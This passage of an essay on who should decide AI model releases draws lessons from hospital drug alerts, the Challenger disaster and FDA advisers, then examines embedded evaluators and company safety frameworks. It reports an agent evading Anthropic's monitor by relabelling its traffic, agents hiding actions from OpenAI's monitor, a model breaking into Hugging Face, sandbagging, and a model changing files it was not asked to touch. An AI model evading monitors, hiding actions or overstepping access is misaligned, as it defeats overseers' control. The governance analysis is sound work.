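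The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians to warn them about the combination, as usual. In the other group, the computer blocked the order, but a clinician could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating on screen that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

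The block made clinicians less likely to order the drug again, as the researchers wanted. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have set off an alert. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

Before the trial, the university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It agreed to the trial on condition that the researchers monitored it monthly. They found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had gone wrong. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The alerts in that group concerned 52 patients, so about one in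 thirteen had such a problem. According to Penn Medicine, the board ended the trial after six months.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The trial also can't show whether the alert did more harm than good, because it measured orders rather than bleeding. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out would require examining what happened to the patients who received both drugs. The result still counts against the assumption, which even the ethics board had made, that a block on a dangerous act must be safe.

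HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reported that Strom later said hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously" and only where there is no alternative. His example was a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A block makes more sense there because it would harm hardly any patients, whereas some patients on warfarin urgently need the antibiotic.

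Softer alerts can also work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that followed patients' health also found a benefit. In one exception, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert designed to shorten antibiotic courses around heart surgery. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it judged a trigger only by how many launches it stopped or how much it improved a test score.

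### Alert fatigue and warnings sorted by severity

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) points out that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones. Unhelpful alerts are common. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others concerned risks that doctors were already handling or that didn't matter for the patient.

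Under the rule for weighing a delay against the harm it prevents, a hard stop would be a poor response to alerts like these. If one alert in eleven is worth acting on, stopping every order is justified only when the harm avoided in that one case is more than eleven times the harm done by each delay. That may be true of a fatal interaction but not of a mild one. A hospital that treats both in the same way will either stop too many harmless orders or teach its doctors to ignore alerts about dangerous ones.

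One solution is to sort alerts by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. The first displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones, while the second did not sort them. The study covered a year of records from 2004 and 2005, with 31,876 alerts at the first centre and 39,474 at the second.

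| Alerts that doctors followed | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The acceptance rate was 100% because the software blocked those orders. Doctors at the other centre overrode about two thirds of the most severe alerts, which shows how much a hard stop adds. The moderate alerts are better evidence about attention, because doctors could override them at both centres. Doctors followed these alerts almost three times as often where the hospital sorted its warnings. A slide on the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that fewer interruptions had left doctors less tired of alerts.

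However, Paterno and colleagues did not assign hospitals or doctors at random. The two centres may have had different patients, staff or habits, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with sorting. The study also measured how often doctors followed alerts rather than how often the alerts were right, and following more alerts helps patients only if the alerts are good.

### Formulas compared with experts

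The drug studies are about what people do with a warning. Other research compares how well formulas and experts combine evidence into a prediction. *Mechanical prediction* uses a formula or statistical rule, while *clinical prediction* relies on the judgement of an expert, who need not be a doctor. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods.

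On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, they beat the experts by only a little or not at all.

The result supports dividing the work between people and a formula. People are often good at collecting information but worse at combining many pieces of it into one judgement. Testers could rate the evidence, including things that no automated test captures, and a fixed formula could turn their ratings into an estimate. In the opening situation, the formula would give the altered files the same weight no matter how much the executives liked the model's coding scores.

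But Grove and colleagues' result supports mechanical estimates more than automatic stops, because an estimate of the chance of a flaw doesn't settle whether to hold the launch. A company could accept the result and still leave that decision to a person.

### From prescriptions to model releases

The clearest lesson from the hospital studies for AI companies is that blocking an action changes behaviour much more than warning against it. There is good reason to expect the same when a company decides whether to release a model. The difference may even be larger, because a company may earn a great deal from a release, while a doctor gains little from prescribing a risky combination of drugs. The studies therefore probably understate how often people with a commercial interest would find a reason to ignore advice.

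A false stop usually does less harm at an AI launch than in medicine. A patient with a serious infection may need an antibiotic today, while most customers can wait a month for a better coding assistant. Delaying a launch usually means lost money and inconvenience, but it can be more serious if, for example, the model would help defenders repair software before criminals attack it or is already in use in a hospital. A strict trigger for such models needs a quick way to release them when the alarm is false. The Pennsylvania clinicians could override the block, but four patients still had problems, so a company should test the override as carefully as the stop.

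Alert fatigue is mainly a problem for people who monitor models in training or use. They may see hundreds of alerts in a week, most of them harmless, much like a doctor with a screen full of pop-ups. For this work, the case for sorting warnings by severity and keeping hard stops for the worst is fairly strong. A release committee may see a few serious warnings a year and can discuss each of them, and it is more likely to suffer from pressure than from fatigue.

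The biggest difference is the number of cases. The Pennsylvania trial recorded 342 alerts, or cases that would have set one off, in about six months. A company that makes ten release decisions a year would need 34 years to collect as many, even if every decision involved a warning. If 5% of its models had a serious flaw, it would see a flawed model every two years on average. It couldn't learn a good threshold from its own failures in a reasonable time, and its models would change greatly in the meantime.

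The formulas that Grove and colleagues reviewed had an advantage here too, because researchers could compare the predictions with known outcomes. A company can build up such a record for small problems, such as altered files or false monitoring alerts, but not for catastrophes. Accuracy on small problems may be a poor guide to accuracy on catastrophes. The doctors also faced a danger that researchers already understood, and drugs, unlike some models, do not behave differently during testing.

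Companies can still try out a trigger before they rely on it. They could apply it to their last ten releases to see which ones it would have stopped, then run it on the next few without acting on the results. If the trigger would have stopped all ten, it is probably too strict, or the company has been taking more risks than it realised. It may be useless if it would have stopped none, although ten releases are too few to show much about rare dangers. Strom and Schinnar similarly argue that hospital software needs formal testing, just as new drugs do, however plausible it looks.

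### When each argument is strongest

The case for automatic triggers is strongest when a company can measure the warning signal well, the possible harm is severe and permanent, and a false alarm causes little more than delay. There should also be few legitimate exceptions, as with the rule against taking isotretinoin in pregnancy. The case is stronger if the harm would come too fast for anyone to intervene, or if the people who would otherwise decide stand to gain from the launch. Suppose a model does well on several demanding tests of its ability to help with biological weapons, and the company wants to publish its weights. The tests may be wrong, but the company can spend months checking them, whereas it could not undo a mistaken release. Deciding beforehand that such a result stops publication would also spare everyone an argument when they are least likely to be fair.

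The case for judgement is strongest when the signal is new, ambiguous or based mostly on guesses, and when stopping could itself hurt people. Koessler and colleagues' argument depends on this uncertainty, and they say it weakens as risk estimates improve. Relying on judgement also requires decision-makers who have time to look at the evidence, can order more tests and don't depend on the launch for their success. Such people could reasonably decide what to do about a hosted model that alters files for unexplained reasons. The company in the opening situation has left that decision to people who have four days to make it and a stake in the launch.

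## Who gives the warning, who decides and who may override it

The testers who found the altered files have no vote on the launch, and the people who have one want it to go ahead. An obvious remedy is to give more authority over the release to the testers, or to somebody who will listen to them. That authority includes at least five different powers, and a company can grant some without the others.

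The power to *raise a warning* lets someone put a concern before the decision-makers without asking a manager first. The power to *demand an answer* lets someone require a written response. The power to *delay* lets someone hold the launch for a limited time, after which it goes ahead unless someone else objects. A *veto* lets someone hold the launch until they are satisfied. The power to *release* lets someone approve the launch if nobody with a veto blocks it.

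Most companies readily let staff raise a warning. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) includes AI safety concerns among the matters that staff can report, and asks them to come forward even if they are unsure whether what they saw counts as misconduct. That protects the flow of information but gives the person reporting no power over a launch. If the testers in the opening situation can only raise a warning, the launch team can acknowledge it and launch anyway. If they can demand an answer, someone has to write down why the six sessions don't matter, and other people can check the explanation. If they can delay the launch by ten days, they could run the several hundred sessions they need.

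### The same warning with four different veto-holders

The hosted model in the earlier example had a 30% chance of a serious flaw after one warning, or 9% if it then passed a second test. The threshold for delaying its release was 10%, because the harm from a month's delay was 1 and the harm from the flaw would be 10.

That bar assumes that whoever decides counts both the cost of delay and the harm in full, and not everyone who might hold the veto does. A product lead who has promised customers a date feels the whole cost of a delay but perhaps only a fifth of the harm, so the lead's bar would be 50%. People blame safety officers for accidents but seldom for lost sales, so a safety officer might count all the harm and a fifth of the cost of delay, giving a bar of 2%. A board committee might use the company's 10%. An outside body that also counts harm to people who never bought the product,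 bringing the total harm to, say, 20, would use 5%.

| Who holds the veto | Bar for holding | After one warning (30%) | After a warning and a pass (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead | 50% | Launch | Launch |
| Safety officer | 2% | Hold | Hold |
| Board committee | 10% | Hold | Launch |
| Outside body | 5% | Hold | Hold |

I invented the numbers in the table. Everyone in it agrees about the evidence, but whether the model launches still depends on who holds the veto. The safety officer's caution isn't necessarily right, because with a 2% threshold the officer would hold this model at the 5% base rate, before anyone had found anything wrong with it.

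How soon each party can act and how much it knows also matter. The product lead and the safety officer can talk to the testers the same day. The committee may meet once a month and see one line on a slide about a "minor file-handling issue". The outside body would probably be even slower. Neither the committee nor the outside body can use its veto in time unless someone closer to the work can delay the launch.

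It therefore makes sense to split the powers. The safety officer could have the power to delay a release by ten days, which costs about a third as much as a month's delay. The committee could have the veto and hear directly from the testers. An executive would still make and sign the release decision.

### Boards and lines of defence inside the company

Banks commonly divide such roles into *three lines of defence*. Jonas Schuett adapted this structure to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). The research and product teams that build a model are the first line and manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors rather than to management.

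Schuett expects the main benefit to be that gaps become visible. In the opening situation, the product team may assume the safety team is investigating the altered files, while the safety team assumes the problem is an ordinary software bug. An auditor wouldn't normally decide whether this launch goes ahead, but might discover that the last five reports of this kind never reached the board.

An ethics board is a more direct way to bring in people without a stake in the launch. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, divide the design into the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. One choice is whether the board's decisions bind the company. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts, but Meta can reject its advice on general policy.

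In 2022 most members of an advisory board at Axon, which makes police equipment, voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon then announced plans for such drones in schools. It paused the plans a few days later amid public criticism, as nine board members resigned. Resignation was the strongest sanction the members had, and they could use it only once. A binding vote would have been stronger, but not by much if the chief executive could replace the members or close the board.

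One of three serious objections to internal bodies is capture. Risk officers depend on the company for their pay and promotion, often work beside the launch team, and may learn which objections its leaders find tiresome. Having them report to the board helps, as does letting only the board dismiss the head of safety, but neither stops risk officers from wanting to get along with their colleagues.

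People who are more independent of a company also tend to have less information about it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit which controls OpenAI kept full control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured, and so must answer for the Hugging Face break-in. It also describes employees making many of the relevant decisions themselves, including how to test a model of unknown ability and whether to supervise it. A board can have the authority to make such decisions without knowing that employees are making them.

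The third objection is that extra reviewers dilute responsibility. One reviewer who expects nobody else to check might catch 80% of flawed models. If four reviewers each catch only 30% because they assume somebody else will look properly, together they catch 76%, even if their mistakes are independent. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards (2013) concluded that the three lines had blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. I think the three-lines model is still useful for an AI company, but only if one named person has to answer for each decision.

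### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, even though they don't owe their careers to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, at first worked with companies informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the organisation as saying it wanted formal arrangements and access commitments but didn't yet have them. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report for Anthropic, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed what Anthropic had chosen to leave out.

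Most outside testing has involved a nearly finished model and API. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded evaluations, but an early trial supports the argument.

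In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. Outside testers could not have found this flaw by sending questions to the model.

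Charnock and colleagues call this arrangement an *embedded assessment*. Independent evaluators get roughly the access an employee has to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

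On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
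| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Evaluators get much more access than a tester with an API would, but less than an employee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointing out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts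 Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

The Slack restriction could matter a good deal, though it may sound petty. The opening situation might include a message from an engineer who saw the model alter files months ago and gave up trying to explain it. Evaluators who can speak only to approved staff are unlikely to find that engineer.

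### Independence and the right to publish

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may question. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that, under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees to be questioned, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

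Money can also compromise independence, since an evaluator that hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften its first report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between companies, and wait for a time before joining a company they have assessed. Rotation and waiting periods have drawbacks, because few people can do the work and a newcomer has to learn the systems from the beginning, which is why the authors consider disclosure particularly important.

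The right to publish may be evaluators' most useful power, and the terms on which they can publish have improved. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring system and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

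Apollo has better terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess.

### When the company and the evaluator disagree

Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence on the same condition, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

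A separate rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Within weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing the arrangement. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the promised access and had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. That makes it hard to say who was right.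 Nightingale expected Apollo to have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

If that happens, a release committee should treat the assessment as a missing result. A company could easily tell the public that outside experts had spent four months in its offices and found no subversion, which would be true but almost worthless as evidence.

Neither OpenAI's published terms nor Anthropic's commitment gives evaluators the power to stop a release. Evaluators can investigate, criticise and, within limits, publish. The strongest escalation Charnock and colleagues discuss is taking a concern to a government body, which they would reserve for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other channels have failed to address. Before that, a senior employee should answer for the company's response, and the board or another oversight body should hear about serious problems. The company should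 also publish which recommendations it will adopt.

Meat inspection, one of their comparisons, shows how much stronger an inspector's position can be. American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so production stops if the inspector leaves. OpenAI can continue training whether or not Apollo's six people are working.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. I still wouldn't give the evaluators a full veto yet, because the company chooses them and would have a strong reason to choose the most agreeable ones if they could block a launch. If they could instead demand a written answer and delay a release for perhaps ten working days, the board would have time to read a bad report, with much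 less risk of permanently blocking a release by mistake. When Apollo recommended in 2025 that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, its recommendation was only advisory.

### What happens to advice without power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs and then makes its own decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations. It was stricter than its advisers in about three quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

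A later and less reassuring study, Daval and colleagues (2023), found that the FDA's decisions agreed with 97% of votes for approval but only 67% of votes against, among votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The two studies cover different years and classify decisions differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the second suggests that the FDA overrides votes against approval more readily than votes for it. In a well-known case from 2020, no committee member voted to accept the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the next year, and three members resigned.

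Even so, the FDA follows most of the advice it gets, and it has reasons to. It doesn't sell the drugs, its officials expect blame if an approved drug kills people, and the committees usually vote in public. An AI company that receives private advice about its own product has none of these reasons. When it departs from advice, I expect it will mostly be more lenient than its advisers recommended, so the FDA's record is poor evidence that advisory bodies will restrain AI companies.

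The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when decision-makers want to go ahead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing.

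NASA officials criticized the recommendation, but one of them said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to recommend launching. The next day, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

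Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In earlier reviews NASA had expected contractors to prove that the shuttle was ready to fly. On that call the burden of proof was reversed, and the engineers couldn't meet it because they had little data and one warm flight had also come back with a damaged seal.

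They shouldn't have needed proof. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. A 13% chance of killing the crew doesn't prove that a launch will fail, but it is more than enough reason to wait for warmer weather.

Giving Thiokol a veto didn't help, because the engineers who understood the seals didn't hold it. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the engineers' objection. Thiokol's fax approving the launch described the temperature data as inconclusive and didn't mention that its engineers had advised against launching.

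### A record of every override

Sometimes overriding a warning is the right decision. A company should be able to do it, but the record should let someone who wasn't in the room understand the warning and find out later whether it was correct. For the altered files, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The warning, in its author's words | "On long tasks the model changes files we didn't ask it to touch. Six sessions in 200. We can't explain it." |
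| Estimates before launch | Testers: 60% that the model is responsible. Decider: 10%. |
| Reasons for proceeding | The product limits which folders the model can reach, and customers can restore earlier versions of their files. |
| Decider | One person, by name |
| Conditions | Folder limits stay on. The testers run 500 more sessions within two weeks. |
| Expiry | 30 days after launch, and for the hosted version only |
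| Later check | On day 30, someone outside the launch team reports what caused the changes and how often customers saw them. |

The testers' own words matter because summaries tend to get milder as they pass through each level of management. If the testers write "we can't explain it" and the committee reads "under investigation", the committee misses the most important part of the report. The testers should see the final record and be able to correct it.

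Naming one person to decide partly addresses the problem of diluted responsibility. The British civil service has a rule of this kind for public spending. If the senior official in a department believes that a plan is improper or poor value for money, the official must object, and can go ahead only if the minister orders it in writing. Under the Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, the official also sends the papers to the public auditor, so the minister can override the objection but can't later deny that it was made.

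When the 30 days end, the model should lose access to customers' files unless the decider signs a new override with new evidence. Otherwise a temporary exception can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The override also shouldn't carry over to the next gate, because folder limits that protect customers of a hosted model do nothing once people can download the weights.

The later check should establish whether the flaw was real, even if nothing terrible happened. Shuttle boosters had come back with damaged seals before the Challenger disaster, and NASA gradually came to accept the damage as normal, as Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A month without complaints about lost files could mean that customers haven't noticed the loss.

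Because both sides have written down a probability, the company can score their forecasts. One common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a real flaw as 1 and a false alarm as 0, so lower scores are better. If the flaw is real, the testers score 0.16 and the decider 0.81. If a bug in the test software caused the warning, the testers score 0.36 and the decider 0.01. One case proves little, but after twenty the board would have some idea whose judgement to trust on which kinds of warning.

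The company should keep the same record when it heeds a warning and holds a model back. If it checks only the overrides, which can show it the launches it should have stopped, it will never learn which models it held back unnecessarily.

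## What company policies and laws require when a warning appears

A company that overrides a warning may also break a public promise. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that set out which test results count and who responds to them, and some laws now require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that legislators increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

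The frameworks mainly cover catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altered customer files are far below that scale, so the testers in the opening situation couldn't use the framework to hold the launch. Their report would matter more if the model also had dangerous abilities. The company might then rely on the claim that the model follows even vague instructions, and the six sessions in which it made unrequested changes would be evidence against that claim.

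A different warning is easier to follow through the frameworks. Suppose the model does unexpectedly well on a test of hacking.

### OpenAI: a recommendation, a decision and a possible reversal

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the test scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If a model scores high on hacking, for example, the group reviews the result and makes a "holistic judgment" about what it means. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by expert testers or an outside laboratory.

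The group also needs a Safeguards Report if it decides the model has High capability. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can ask for more tests of the safeguards, or it can recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or narrower access. Under the framework, it should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours the milder responses.

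The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's advice or decide without it, since under the framework the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final authority within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports. The board can reverse a decision, which gives it something close to a veto, but only if it hears about the problem in time. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so testers have at least one way to find out what happened to their warning.

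A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale internal use. If the ability is Critical, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is the closest the framework comes to an automatic trigger, but people first have to agree that the model is Critical.

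### When nobody can rule a capability out

*Precautionary classification* means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold when the evidence can't rule that out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework describes the company classifying a model this way even without direct evidence that it had crossed the threshold. This practice reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced.

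Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that the model has High hacking ability. If the company applied safeguards only when High ability was more likely than not, it would release the model without them. Under precautionary classification, the model gets the safeguards. If they would prevent 100 units of harm from a model with High ability, and their drawbacks amount to 1 unit, the earlier rule for delays justifies them whenever the chance of High ability is above 1%. A 20% chance is clearly enough.

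The same reasoning is harder to accept at the Critical level, because the consequence can be a halt in development. If a halt causes a loss of 30 units and prevents the same harm of 100, the probability of danger needed to justify it rises to 30%. A Critical model could do far more than 100 units of harm, which would lower that probability. But a company that expects a halt to be expensive has an incentive to conclude that its tests have ruled out the danger.

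Precautionary classification also covers missing results. A test that crashed can't rule anything out, so the model stays in the higher class until another test succeeds. OpenAI has a related rule for *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, they should use a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. The company also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better ways to elicit it.

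The phrase "rule out" is the weak point. No test can completely exclude a dangerous ability, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and neither of OpenAI's documents gives a number.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was, as a precaution, planning as though every new model could pose High risk. If every new model counts as High, the label no longer distinguishes between them, though the safeguards still apply. The debate then moves to the Critical threshold, where a mistake in either direction has more serious consequences.

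### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to show that they are.

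The last condition matters most. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a careless third company. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the third company was at 2, two developers at 8 could both drop to 3 and still satisfy the condition. They would then have to rely on the judgement that the drop adds little risk, and competition makes such judgements unreliable.

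Rivals' models can also affect a decision without anyone invoking the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary assessments of safeguards. OpenAI has to make a public announcement only if it formally adjusts its requirements, so outsiders may never learn how much a rival's model influenced an ordinary approval.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

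On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A rule covering every model above a known capability level is safer than one that applies only when a company thinks a model is dangerous, because the company may underestimate the danger.

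eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also describes OpenAI preparing another version of the framework while its largest training run was on hold. In November the company described safety reviews between research, internal use and external use, along with safety cases to support them. The April 2025 text has only partial rules for internal use, so these reviews fill a real gap. But there is no public sign of a finished replacement as of early December 2026. Until one appears, the April 2025 text is still the fullest public account of who at OpenAI recommends, who decides and what counts as an exception, even though OpenAI itself considers it out of date.

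### Anthropic: a published argument instead of a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie required safeguards more strictly to a model's dangerous abilities. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use biological weapons, so it needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language summary of a Bloomberg report, if Anthropic couldn't put those protections in place at once, it had to find a temporary solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

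Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on explanation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the safety improvements the company plans to make. The policy also separates what Anthropic intends to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

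In our example, the hacking score would be evidence in Anthropic's next assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would decide whether the risk was acceptable. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, oversee them. Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report, as METR has done, but they can't stop a release.

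The earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under version 3, Anthropic would delay development if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and it had a considerable lead over its competitors. If a rival was close behind, the policy would no longer commit Anthropic to wait. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic doesn't need to show that a rival has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

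One reasonable argument for the change is that a rival close behind could expose the public to much the same danger anyway. But Anthropic's own chief executive estimates that leading developers are usually only a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold. A company can also pause when its policy doesn't require it to, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but nobody outside the company can insist on such a pause.

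### Google DeepMind and Meta

If the hacking score crossed one of Google's alert thresholds, staff would carry out the review described earlier and prepare a response. The framework's February 2025 version gave three examples of internal councils that might approve the response: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google therefore had some freedom over whom to ask.

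Under the same version, if a model reached a critical level for misuse, general release had to wait until the appropriate body judged the safety case adequate. The councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group because they approve rather than recommend, but they are still part of Google. The 2025 version also said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which is a looser condition than OpenAI's.

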